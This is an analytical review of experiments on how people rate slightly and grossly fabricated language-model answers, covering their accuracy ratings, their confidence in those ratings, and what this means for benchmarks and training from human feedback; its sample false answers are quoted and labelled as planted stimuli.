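# Why people rate minor hallucinations as accurate while expressing low confidence in those ratings

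## Background: hallucinations, accuracy ratings and human feedback

People tend to rate an answer from a language model (a text-generating program like the one behind ChatGPT) as more accurate when it contains a small fabrication than when it contains a large one, but they are less confident in those ratings. The finding comes mainly from *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes an online experiment with 560 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average confidence was lower for slightly false answers than for grossly false or correct ones, though it stayed above the midpoint.

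This pattern matters in practice because companies and researchers collect large numbers of these ratings to evaluate and train language models. They usually don't record how confident people were in their ratings.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is false or made-up content that a language model presents as fact. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) similarly defines it as plausible output containing fabricated or inaccurate information, and stresses that it can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

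Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors: 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from answers in which a model admits uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The argument for the distinction is that an answer beginning "I am not sure, but maybe" prompts readers to check it, while a wrong answer in a firm tone gives them no cue to do so.

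The false answers in the experiments on human raters meet this stricter definition, at least in tone. The researchers instructed language models to write them without any warning that the text might be speculative or incorrect. Any doubt participants felt about a slightly false answer should therefore not have come from hedging in the answer.

It is disputable whether a falsehood written on request counts as a hallucination, since some definitions reserve the word for errors that stem from a model's own limitations. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) used the word for such falsehoods in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, the experiment from which the 2025 one took its three kinds of answer. They defended the usage by noting that the makers of established test sets also insert false information deliberately. For research on readers, how an error looks matters more than where it came from, but the experiments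 do assume that planted errors look much like spontaneous ones.

Both experiments drew their questions from TruthfulQA, a public set of 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and finance, many of which touch on popular misconceptions. For each question the researchers prepared three answers of two or three sentences:

- A genuine answer is the model's straightforward reply, which the researchers checked against reliable sources and found correct.
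- A minor hallucination is a mostly true answer with subtle fabrications added. The researchers gave the model the genuine answer and told it to change some details or add a twist, with no drastic changes, and to keep the result believable.
- A major hallucination is an answer with substantial and noticeable fabrications. The model again had to try to keep it believable.

One question in the 2024 study asked what colour the Sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer is white. In the minor hallucination, the Sun "surprisingly" has a "pale violet hue". In the major one, it is "a brilliant shade of neon green", and the world's space agencies keep this a closely guarded secret.

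"Minor" describes how far the text departs from the truth and how noticeable the departure is, not how important the error is. The question in the example asked only about colour, so a reader who accepts pale violet has the wrong answer, even if they reasonably think it is nearer to white than neon green is. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers instructed the model to alter "minor but important information". In both studies, they also ran an automated entailment check, which tests whether one text is consistent with another. They kept a question only if two language models agreed that neither of its false answers was consistent with the genuine one.

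### The two questions a rater answers

A rater is anyone who judges a model's output, whether a study participant, a paid annotator or an ordinary user. In the 2025 experiment, each rater answered two questions about every response.

The first question asked how accurate the answer was, from 1 ("Completely inaccurate") to 5 ("Completely accurate"), and this rating is the answer's perceived accuracy. The 2024 study used the same scale and labeled every point, with "Somewhat inaccurate" at 2, "Unsure" at 3 and "Somewhat accurate" at 4. It had no separate question about confidence.

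The second question, which Nahar and colleagues added in 2025, asked raters how confident they were in the accuracy rating they had just given, from 1 ("Not at all confident") to 5 ("Extremely confident"). This confidence is the rater's own and is separate from the confident tone of a text, which is what Kim and colleagues mean. A reader can easily be unsure how to rate an answer that sounds certain.

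Accuracy and confidence ratings do not have to rise and fall together. Someone can rate the neon-green Sun answer 1 for accuracy and 5 for confidence because it is obviously absurd. The same person might rate the pale violet Sun answer 4 for accuracy but 3 for confidence, because they think it is probably about right but are not sure.

Researchers must set a cutoff on the scale to score accuracy ratings as right or wrong. In 2024, Nahar and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as correct for a genuine answer and a 1 or 2 as correct for a false one. The detection rate is the share of false answers that people rate as inaccurate. Two of the five options count as correct in each case, so a rater who picked at random would be right 40% of the time. An "Unsure" rating for a false answer counts as a failure to detect it. This rule is strict, but it is hard to avoid if every rating must count as right or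 wrong.

Two further terms describe how well a person's confidence indicates whether their judgments are correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct. Resolution is how well confidence separates correct judgments from wrong ones. A rater who is 70% sure of each of a hundred ratings and gets seventy right has perfect calibration but no resolution, because their confidence is the same for the thirty mistakes as for the correct ratings.

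Resolution is the more important of the two for anyone who wants to use raters' doubts. Lower confidence in ratings of minor hallucinations would help to find errors if the raters who were fooled were also the ones who hesitated, but it would help much less if those who spotted the fabrication hesitated just as much. Nahar and colleagues reported average confidence for each kind of answer, which is consistent with either case.

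### Where people's ratings go

Human feedback means people's ratings, preferences or clicks that are used to evaluate or train a model. Developers use it at three main points when building language models.

Human accuracy ratings are used to make benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which researchers compare models. To measure how often a model hallucinates, somebody has to decide which of its answers are hallucinations. Automatic methods exist, but Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, still call human evaluation the gold standard. Their benchmark has 827 questions in Arabic, and people labelled the answers that 17 models gave. Besides labels for hallucinated and sound answers, they used a "partial" hallucination label for answers that address the main question properly but add fabricated facts. Partial hallucinations are similar to minor hallucinations but milder, since a minor hallucination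 can get the main point wrong, as in the violet Sun example. Alansari and Luqman look for partial hallucinations among answers already judged not hallucinated, so an answer is counted as sound if the labeller overlooks the invented detail.

People also compare models directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the Arena leaderboard among its measures of language ability. Visitors to Arena see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer, and these votes are used to rank the models. Voters can prefer an answer for reasons other than accuracy, and errors can affect their votes only if they notice them.

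The third use is training. Developers ask annotators which of two answers is better, or gather thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. Nahar and colleagues included "like" and "dislike" buttons in their 2024 study for this reason, modeling them on the buttons in ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, uses the clicks internally to improve its models. People's contributions still matter in 2026. OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among GPT-5.6's training data in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Developers often use people's preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then use those scores to train the language model.

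Labels, votes and clicks don't record how sure the person was. If a rater marks an answer containing a minor hallucination as "mostly accurate" but doubts that rating, the benchmark or training run uses the rating with no record of the doubt.

### The errors readers meet now

Language models make fewer factual errors than they did when this research began. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and tested it on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the new model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, and warns that error rates on them are far higher than in everyday use.

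The company also published an overall hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, against 12.2% for Sol. These figures warrant some caution. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the announcement temporarily showed 2% and 9.4% before returning to the original figures, and that two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the test, not even the number of items in it. Both pairs of figures put Astra well below its predecessor. But progress may not be steady from one release to the next. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers who tried it complained of more hallucinations, despite its high benchmark scores.

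The test on flagged conversations is limited because users can flag only the errors they notice. Flagged conversations are good evidence about visible mistakes but much weaker evidence about the mistakes readers accept, which are the kind a minor hallucination is meant to imitate.

Journalists and researchers describe the remaining errors in similar terms. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, and the trouble in 2026 comes from plausible citations, mostly correct summaries, and wrong answers in a confident tone. Its examples include *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, in which the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations. The book's author had presumably read them without noticing anything wrong.

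Students' accounts are consistent with this. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a thematic analysis of students' comments, found that they mostly reported invented citations and facts. This is probably because such errors are easy to verify, while flawed reasoning in an unfamiliar field goes unnoticed. Shao, however, gives fake citations as an example of the subtle hallucinations that fact-checkers struggle with. Both can be right, because how subtle an error is depends partly on what the reader does. A fake citation is obvious only to a reader who looks it up.

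That makes checking important, but Scientific American suggests that users may become less inclined to double-check as AI improves at many tasks, and so miss the errors that remain. This is conjecture, but it is reasonable, because checking seems less useful when readers find fewer mistakes.

The answers in the experiments came from older models. Nahar and colleagues used the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo for the 2024 study, and the 2025 study used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, prompted in August 2024. Because the researchers asked the models for falsehoods, the lower error rates of current models do not by themselves make the results out of date, but a change in how convincing fabricated answers are could do so. In 2024 Nahar and colleagues thought a large change unlikely, because earlier research had found that larger versions of GPT-2 brought diminishing gains in the credibility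 of fake news. Extrapolating from a 2019 model to those of 2026 is a long stretch, however. If the extrapolation fails, readers today face fabrications that are harder to spot than the ones the participants saw, and the detection rates from these experiments are too optimistic.

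## The 2025 experiment that asked for both accuracy and confidence

Chatbots had begun to attach web search results to their answers, and Nahar and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use those results to catch hallucinations. Confidence was one of several things they measured. They therefore had little reason to design the experiment to produce low confidence in ratings of minor hallucinations, but the design is also poorly suited to explaining it.

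The manuscript first appeared in April 2025. Its first author, Nahar, reports that *Computers in Human Behavior* accepted it that August, and the bibliography site dblp lists it as article 108763 in volume 173 (2025). The authors posted their latest manuscript after the acceptance, so its figures probably match the published ones.

### Design

The participants all lived in the United States. The researchers divided them into three groups:

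- 191 people saw only the answers, with no search results.
- 192 people also saw a fixed set of search results for each question.
- 177 people could run searches of their own.

Each participant rated nine answers: three genuine, three with minor hallucinations and three with major ones. The answers came from a pool covering 54 TruthfulQA questions. The study used three language models, which makes the results less likely to reflect one model's style. Participants gave accuracy and confidence ratings and also evaluated the model itself.

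Six of the nine answers were therefore false, a far higher share than a chatbot user would normally see. If participants noticed this, they may have become more suspicious than they would be in everyday use, but the ratings show little sign of it. In the group without search results, the average accuracy rating across all three kinds of answer was 3.55, on the accurate side of the scale.

### Ratings with no search results

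The group without search results shows the pattern most clearly, because these people could rely only on the text and their own knowledge. The table gives their average ratings and indicates whether search raised or lowered the accuracy ratings.

| Kind of answer | Accuracy, no search results | Confidence, no search results | Accuracy with search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.91 | Higher among people who ran their own searches |
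| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.53 | Fell to about 3.4 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 3.74 | Fell |

Participants rated genuine answers as the most accurate, followed by minor hallucinations and then major ones. Minor hallucinations scored 0.32 points below genuine answers and 0.65 points above major hallucinations, so their ratings were about twice as close to those of genuine answers as to those of major hallucinations. The 2024 experiment found the same order.

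Confidence was highest for genuine answers, lower for major hallucinations and lowest for minor ones, so it did not simply fall as answers became less accurate. Minor hallucinations also received the lowest confidence in both groups that had search results, so the dip does not depend on people having nothing to check the answers against.

The dip in confidence was small. Average confidence in ratings of minor hallucinations was 3.53, which was 0.38 points below that for genuine answers and 0.21 points below that for major hallucinations. A gap of 0.21 would result if about one rating in five dropped by a single point and the rest stayed the same. Participants were still fairly confident in their ratings of the slightly false answers.

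The answers with major hallucinations contained fabrications that the researchers meant to be noticeable, yet their average accuracy rating was 3.01, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. Participants were still more confident in these ratings than in their ratings of minor hallucinations. This combination is hard to interpret because very different sets of ratings can produce the same average.

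### What search changed

Search helped, though only modestly for minor hallucinations. Both groups with search results rated false answers as less accurate than the group without them did. The people who ran their own searches also rated genuine answers as more accurate than the other groups did, so they must have become somewhat better at telling true answers from false ones. If search had only made them warier of everything they read, their ratings of genuine answers would have fallen. The evidence is weaker for the group with fixed results. Their ratings of genuine answers did not rise, so their lower ratings of false answers could reflect only general wariness.

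The accuracy rating for minor hallucinations fell only slightly, from 3.66 to about 3.4, which is still on the accurate side of the scale. If everyone fooled by an answer rated it 4 and everyone who spotted the fabrication rated it 2, an average of 3.66 would mean that 83% of raters were fooled, and an average of 3.4 would mean that 70% were. Real ratings are more scattered, but in this simplified case search helped about 13 more raters in every 100 spot the fabrication, and most raters still accepted the false answer.

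Poor search results cannot explain much of this. Nahar and colleagues found that about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, so most participants in the search groups could have corrected the error using information on their screens or a click away. Some may not have read the results closely. Others may have seen that the results confirmed the main subject and missed the detail that differed. Still others may have noticed the difference but thought the answer was close enough. The average ratings are compatible with all three explanations, and each would call for a different remedy. A better search tool, for example, would do little for someone who saw the discrepancy and judged it unimportant.

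Participants who ran their own searches were more confident overall than the others, but their confidence in ratings of minor hallucinations did not rise significantly.

The result fairly safely rules out that access to search made people much more confident about slightly false answers, but it may still have had a small effect. If people's average confidence varied with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which is an assumption and not a reported figure, groups of this size would have had a good chance of revealing a rise of about a quarter of a point but could easily have missed a rise of a tenth of a point.

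Participants with search results also thought less of the model, which was reasonable because most of the answers they saw were false. The same reaction would be less helpful in everyday use, because thinking less of a chatbot after catching one mistake doesn't necessarily make a person better at finding the next.

### People who enjoy thinking

Nahar and colleagues also looked at need for cognition, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful, analytical thinking. Participants high in this trait were better at judging major hallucinations, rating them as less accurate than other participants did, but they showed no such advantage with minor hallucinations or genuine answers.

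People higher in need for cognition were more confident about all three kinds of answer, but they were no better than others at rating minor hallucinations.

This matters when confidence ratings are used as a warning signal. Suppose a developer gives more weight to raters who report more confidence. For major hallucinations, this rule would tend to favour people who judge them well, but for minor ones it would favour people who enjoy thinking, and the experiment gives no reason to think their ratings are more accurate. Comparing one person's confidence across several answers would avoid this particular problem, because their general level of confidence would cancel out.

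The finding is a correlation, because researchers can't assign people to enjoy thinking. Some of it may come from how people use rating scales, since someone who readily agrees that they like hard problems may also readily choose a high number for their confidence. That would explain greater confidence overall, but not better judgment of major hallucinations alone. At least part of the result therefore seems to reflect a real difference in how people dealt with the answers.

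### The authors' explanation

Nahar and colleagues suggest that people were less confident about minor hallucinations because they found them "more perplexing" than the other answers. This is plausible because a minor hallucination partly fits what a well-informed reader knows and partly contradicts it, whereas a genuine answer fits and a major hallucination often contradicts it openly.

The experiment did not test this idea, however. The researchers inferred from the low confidence that the answers were perplexing, then used the perplexity to explain the low confidence. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would have needed to measure perplexity separately. For instance, they could have asked participants which words had made them hesitate, then checked whether those who pointed to the fabricated detail were less confident.

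"Perplexing" also leaves unclear what the reader has noticed. One reader may report low confidence because they suspect the words "pale violet", but still give the answer a 4 because the rest seems right. Another may report low confidence because they don't know much about the Sun, without suspecting any particular detail.

### How firm the confidence gap is

The comparison between minor and major hallucinations matters most here because it distinguishes the observed pattern from a simple decline in confidence as answers get worse. Within each group, Nahar and colleagues ran an overall test of whether confidence differed among genuine answers, minor hallucinations, and major hallucinations, but they reported no separate test of minor against major. An overall test can be significant just because confidence in genuine answers differs from confidence in both kinds of hallucination, so it does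 not show whether the 0.21-point gap between minor and major hallucinations is more than chance.

The difference of 0.21 is probably not an accident of which people took part. With 191 people, it is more than two standard errors from zero, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance, as long as the difference between a person's two averages has a standard deviation below about 1.45 points. A standard deviation that large would be surprising, because the scale is only four points long and each average is taken over three ratings.

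The agreement among the three groups adds a little evidence that minor hallucinations draw less confidence than major ones. If both drew equal confidence, the minor ones would still come out lower in all three groups one time in eight by chance.

A harder problem is that the researchers seem to have averaged each participant's ratings across questions, combining the three ratings for each kind of answer, before running their main tests. The evidence is in the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation. With three kinds of answer, 560 people and three groups, an analysis of one average per person for each kind has (3 − 1) × (560 − 3) = 1,114 degrees of freedom, which is the number Nahar and colleagues report. An analysis of the individual ratings would have started from 5,040 data points. Another of their tests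 has 569 degrees of freedom, four fewer than the 573 averages from the 191 people without search results.

Averaging in this way accounts for differences between people but not between questions. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, illustrates the risk with two possible titles for one imaginary study. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Researchers prefer the second title, but a test that ignores variation between words supports only the first. Similarly, the tests by Nahar and colleagues support a claim about how people rated these particular fabrications, but the claim of interest is about minor hallucinations in general.

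Averaging over test items can be defended. *An investigation of parafoveal masks with the incremental boundary paradigm*, a study of reading, rotated lists of words through six conditions so that each word appeared equally often in every condition. The paper argues that averaging over the words is correct because differences between the lists then cannot produce differences between the conditions. Nahar and colleagues had a genuine answer to every question, as well as versions with a minor and a major hallucination, so a similar rotation would keep an unusually hard question from affecting one kind of answer more than the others.

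But the reply works less well here than for the reading study, where the same word appeared in every condition. Here only the question stays the same, and each fabrication appears in just one version of the answer. If a few of the 54 minor hallucinations happened to be especially baffling, rotating the questions would not remove their influence on the average.

How much this could matter depends on how widely the gap varies between questions, which the published averages don't show. With 54 questions, a confidence gap of 0.21 would be less than two standard errors if its standard deviation across questions were more than about 0.77 points. That spread is large but not absurd, given that the errors range from a wrong colour to a wrong point of law. For the gap in accuracy ratings, the standard deviation would have to be more than about 2.4 points, which is hardly possible. It is therefore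 safe to expect that people would rate a new set of minor hallucinations as more accurate than major ones. They would probably also be less confident in those ratings, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Analyzing the individual ratings could settle the point and also show whether the participants who were fooled were the ones who hesitated. Nahar and colleagues state that their data are on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, but the repository does not appear to be public. Even with the full data, three ratings of each kind per participant would be too few to measure how well any one person's confidence tracks their mistakes. Researchers would have to pool ratings from many people and distinguish those who are generally hesitant from those who hesitate only over particular ratings.

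The mixture of answers may have influenced the ratings too. Every participant saw all three kinds, and a subtle fabrication may look more accurate to someone who has just read an outlandish one. People who saw only genuine answers and minor hallucinations, as users of a good chatbot mostly would, might rate the hallucinations more harshly, or they might be less wary and accept them more readily.

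The participants came from one country, took part online and had nothing at stake in getting the answer right. The accuracy ratings, the confidence ratings or both could be different for a patient reading about a drug dose, who has more reason to check the answer, or for a doctor, who has more knowledge to check it with.

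## Experiments that varied the size of the error without asking about confidence

Experiments other than the 2025 one have also found that people rate model output with small errors as accurate. Researchers planted errors of different sizes in the output and recorded how people judged it, without asking how sure they were. Their results make this part of the finding fairly secure. They are weaker evidence of why people accept small errors, because the small errors usually differ from the large ones in more than size.

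### The 2024 warning experiment

Nahar and colleagues ran their earlier experiment in January 2024 to test whether a warning helps people notice hallucinations. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies, and kept the results of 419. Each person judged 18 answers to different questions: six genuine answers, six minor hallucinations and six major ones, in random order. Next to every answer, 212 participants saw a warning, modelled on one in ChatGPT, that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw no warning.

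| Kind of answer | Mean accuracy rating, no warning | Mean accuracy rating, warning | Judged correctly, no warning | Judged correctly, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | 72% | 72% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

When people saw no warning, their average accuracy rating for minor hallucinations fell almost exactly halfway between those for genuine answers and major hallucinations. The differences between the three kinds of answer were all statistically significant and large. The kind of answer accounted for 59% of the relevant variation in accuracy ratings (measured by partial eta squared), compared with 2% for the warning.

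Participants who saw the warning caught about one more minor hallucination in every 15 and one more major hallucination in every 11. They rated genuine answers no lower, so the warning did not just make them suspicious of everything. It helped slightly more with major hallucinations, which were already easier to spot, so the difference in detection rates between major and minor hallucinations grew from 23 percentage points to 26.

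In the 2025 experiment, people without search results gave genuine answers the same average rating as the unwarned participants had in 2024, but rated both kinds of hallucination about 0.4 points higher. The newer models may have written more convincing falsehoods, which Nahar and colleagues had thought unlikely. The two experiments also differed in their instructions and procedure, so the comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation.

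### Below chance, but not blind

Without a warning, participants put 25% of minor hallucinations on the inaccurate side of the scale, marked another 25% "Unsure" and put the remaining 50% on the accurate side. For major hallucinations, the shares were 48%, 24% and 27%. The 25% detection rate for minor hallucinations is below the 40% that random clicking would produce, partly because the scoring rule counts "Unsure" as a miss.

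Leaving out the "Unsure" ratings changes the results for major hallucinations more than for minor ones. Of the remaining ratings, 64% were right for major hallucinations and 34% for minor ones. Random clicking would now be right half the time, so people who gave a definite rating did better than chance on major hallucinations and worse than chance on minor ones. Counting "Unsure" ratings as wrong lowers both figures but does not create the difference between them.

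Although participants did worse than chance on minor hallucinations, they had some ability to tell them from genuine answers. They were nearly three times as likely to reject a minor hallucination as a genuine answer. That ability was too weak to overcome their tendency to accept what they read. Someone clicking at random would have rejected 40% of all answers, genuine ones included, but participants rejected only 9% of genuine answers.

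The "Unsure" option was also this experiment's closest measure of doubt, and participants chose it only slightly more often for minor hallucinations than for major ones. Unwarned participants chose it for 24.6% of minor hallucinations, 24.3% of major ones and 18.9% of genuine answers. Participants who saw the warning chose it for 22.5% of minor hallucinations and 19.9% of major ones, at most a slight difference in the direction of the 2025 result. The 2024 data therefore offer little independent support for the dip in confidence, but they don't contradict it, since choosing "Unsure" about accuracy is not a confidence rating.

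### Likes and dislikes

Across both groups, participants liked 71% of genuine answers, 52% of minor hallucinations and 34% of major ones. They disliked 10%, 28% and 48% respectively, and shared 11% to 15% of each kind.

Minor hallucinations thus received nearly two likes for every dislike, while major ones received more dislikes than likes. The warning raised the share of minor hallucinations that people disliked from 25% to 30%, but had no significant effect on likes. It seems to have led some people who would otherwise have clicked nothing to click dislike, but few who would otherwise have clicked like.

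Participants who gave minor hallucinations higher accuracy ratings also tended to like more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). The correlation was lower for genuine answers, at 0.44, perhaps because people who accept an answer as true still have other reasons to like it or not. Nahar and colleagues see the overall pattern as a hopeful sign for models that learn from human feedback, since people like true answers most. That is fair on average, but a like was still the most likely response to any one minor hallucination.

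### How much of the result comes from the material

Nahar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for subtle fabrications in one case and noticeable ones in the other, so we would expect people to detect the second kind more often. To that extent, the experiment confirms that GPT-3.5 produced what the prompts requested.

The instructions did not determine how strong the effect would be, however. People put half of the minor hallucinations and more than a quarter of the major ones on the accurate side of the scale, and those rates are findings about these readers and this material. The experiment can't show that, as a general rule, people accept errors because they are small, since the researchers defined minor and major errors partly by how hard they would be to see.

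The answers about Napoleon's height differ in more than the size of the error. The genuine answer gives his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below the average for adult men. In the minor hallucination, he is 5 feet 4 inches tall, notably shorter than the average man of his era, which explains his nickname, "Little Corporal". In the major hallucination, he is 7 feet 2 inches tall and towers over other men, "contrary to popular belief".

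The second error is larger, at about 20 inches against 2.5. But it also contradicts the common belief that Napoleon was short and draws attention to the contradiction, while the first error agrees with that belief. People might be less willing to accept a 2.5-inch error in the other direction, which would make Napoleon 5 feet 9. Because TruthfulQA focuses on misconceptions, this problem could affect many of the 54 questions.

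The larger and smaller errors also differ in tone. The answer about a neon green Sun mentions a secret kept by the world's space agencies, which could make readers suspicious even if they didn't know the Sun's colour. When participants were asked afterwards why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 71% chose unverifiable claims from a list of reasons, 58% chose logical errors and 58% chose a lack of common sense. Readers can find all of these in the text without knowing the right answer, but a changed height or date gives them no such clue.

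A cleaner experiment would keep the wording fixed and change only the number, giving Napoleon's height as 5 feet 4 to some readers, 5 feet to others and 7 feet 2 to the rest. If readers still caught larger errors more often, the size of the error would explain part of the difference in detection.

### An earlier study with pairs of answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, while others contained one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The researchers also varied the length and added versions with spelling or grammar mistakes. They used the same instructions for minor and major errors, except for the word "minor" or "major", and did not ask GPT-4 to make the errors subtle or noticeable.

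People then saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Together, 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged all 5,280 pairs. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well-educated readers rather than specialists in the subjects of the questions.

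Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every player starts with the same number of points (here 1,000) and gains or loses points with each result. A version that leads another by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) against it, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half, so equal ratings give 50%. The table shows the ratings of the longer answers, which were about 100 words long, and the correct version's expected score against each of the others.

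| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Correct version wins (crowd) | Expert rating | Correct version wins (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | – | 1162 | – |
| One minor error | 1074 | 52% | 1137 | 54% |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 58% | 1024 | 69% |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 59% | 892 | 83% |

A single minor error made almost no difference to how either group judged an answer. The crowd preferred the correct version 52% of the time, which is close to an even split. The crowd's 17-point gap is about one standard error, by a rough calculation from the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The experts' 25-point gap is well within the range expected from chance, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

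The experts penalized major errors more than the crowd did. They would choose the correct answer over one with several major errors about five times in six, while the crowd would do so about three times in five. The crowd hardly distinguished several major errors from several minor ones. Its ratings for the two were only seven points apart, which means it would prefer the version with minor errors 51% of the time. Yet the major errors could be ridiculous, as in an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

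Nahar and colleagues' participants rated major hallucinations clearly lower than minor ones, but Wu and Aji's crowd did not, which is hard to square with the idea that people miss small errors and catch large ones. The task may explain the difference, since the crowd had to say which answer was better overall, and accuracy was only one consideration. Length also influenced the crowd, who preferred a 100-word answer with several major errors to a correct 50-word answer by an expected 58% to 42%. The experts preferred the correct answer in that case, but they too favoured a long answer with one minor error over a short correct one.

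In a further round, Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The correct version's expected score against a version with one minor error rose from 54% when experts judged overall quality to 63% when they judged accuracy. People may sometimes notice a small error and let it go, which would explain the rise, but there were so few expert comparisons that it could be due to chance. Asking specifically about accuracy doesn't help people who haven't found the error, and with the crowd, the correct version scored only 54%. The crowd also rated answers with several minor errors slightly more accurate than answers with one.

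Both groups also declared more ties than the two language models that judged the same answers, and the experts declared more than the crowd. Wu and Aji call this indecisiveness, but people may also choose a tie when they are confident that two answers are equally good.

Crowd workers and experts agreed on individual pairs only slightly more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa between the two groups was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure covers only the 200 pairs that both groups judged, and many of those pairs had answers of nearly equal quality, which gave people little to agree on. Still, a crowd worker's choice was almost no help in predicting what an expert would choose for the same pair.

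The material also has weaknesses. In the example about stress, the "minor errors" include sleeping ten hours and seeing a meditation guide called John Zen. The sleep advice is questionable rather than clearly false, and raters could not know whether John Zen exists without looking him up, so those who accepted these details were not necessarily careless.

### Lay readers in 2026

Recent work with current chatbots suggests that people still miss small errors. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or finding a flat. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the requirements in their brief, for example by scheduling a smart lock installation after the one-week deadline. Participants could catch these errors without outside knowledge by comparing the answer with the brief.

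Participants named the planted mistake in 38% of cases, and in 30% when the assistant had first asked them questions about their preferences. Most thought of themselves as careful, with 143 of the 180 saying that in daily life they always or often compare options and check details when working with AI. The instructions never mentioned errors, so some people may have seen a mistake and not bothered to report it, which in practice does as much harm as not noticing it.

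A small pilot for the same study is closer to the case of minor hallucinations. Each of 21 people saw one answer that broke a requirement and another that contradicted a source they could open. Six identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from the main experiment because they feared too few people would catch them to reveal differences between conditions. The sample is too small to estimate the detection rate precisely, but a high rate is unlikely given that only one person caught the error.

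People can do much better in other circumstances. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a neuroimaging study, recorded brain activity while 27 people judged 120 items each, and they were right 84% of the time. They did best when the model got a relation between things wrong (91%) and worst when it got an attribute wrong, such as a colour or size (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy was above 84% on all three types of hallucination, so they must have done worse on the items without hallucinations. They apparently erred towards suspicion, unlike the participants of Nahar and colleagues, who erred towards acceptance.

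The most likely reason is the task, because someone who spends a session sorting hallucinations from sound text reads differently from someone rating answers or planning a purchase. The items may also have been easier, and a high score on one set of errors is weak evidence of how people would score on another. Still, low detection is not a fixed limit for untrained people.

### Skilled readers

Skill helps people catch more errors, but the available studies don't show that it makes small errors as visible as large ones. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the size of the error numerically. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an automatic judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos. They then saw the judge's scores and the reasons for them, and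 said how far they agreed with each score.

The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, leaving 26 usable planted errors. The teachers detected 29% of those that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The planted scores looked just like the others on the screen, so the rise is much harder to attribute to sensational wording here. With fewer than nine errors of each size on average, the exact percentages could easily shift in a larger study, but the steady increase is what one would expect if size itself mattered.

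The low rates are striking because the teachers had already formed their own opinion of every video, and their instructions told them that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores. They could also partly distinguish the planted scores from the sound ones. In a random pairing of the two, their agreement ratings would be higher for the sound score 77% of the time. But scores for teaching quality are matters of judgment, so a teacher may accept a score two points from their own as a reasonable difference of opinion, which is harder to do with a wrong date.

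Wu and Aji found a similar pattern. Their experts were much better than the crowd at rejecting major errors but scarcely better at rejecting a single minor error. On these figures, education helped mainly with the errors that were easier to find, so it widened the gap between how well people rejected major and minor errors. The sample of 200 comparisons is too small to be sure.

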